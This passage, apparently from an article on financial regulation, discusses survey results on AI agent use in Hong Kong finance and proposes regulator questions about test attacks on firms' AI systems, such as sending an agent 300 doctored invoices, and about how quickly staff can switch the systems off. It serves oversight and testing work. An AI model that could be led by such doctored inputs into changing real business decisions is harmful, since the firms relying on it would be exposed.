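A survey of 20 large financial institutions by Hong Kong's securities regulator in July and August 2026 leaves a similar gap. According to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*, 30% used agents, another 25% were running pilots, and 90% had connected AI tools to their internal systems. The reported results also cover cyber defence and practical obstacles, but not how many institutions had tried to manipulate their own agents. The regulator said it wants controls that match what each system is allowed to do, without requiring a person to approve every action. Under that approach, an agent that can release payments should face much harder tests than one that summarises documents.

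The Bank and the FCA could close the gap with a few questions in their next survey. They would need to ask when a firm last ran a test attack on an AI system it uses, how many attempts it made and whether a successful attack could have changed a real business decision. They could also ask how long staff took to switch the system off the last time they tried. Asking only whether a firm "tests its AI" wouldn't be enough, because one firm might answer yes after reading its supplier's report and another after sending its agent 300 doctored invoices.
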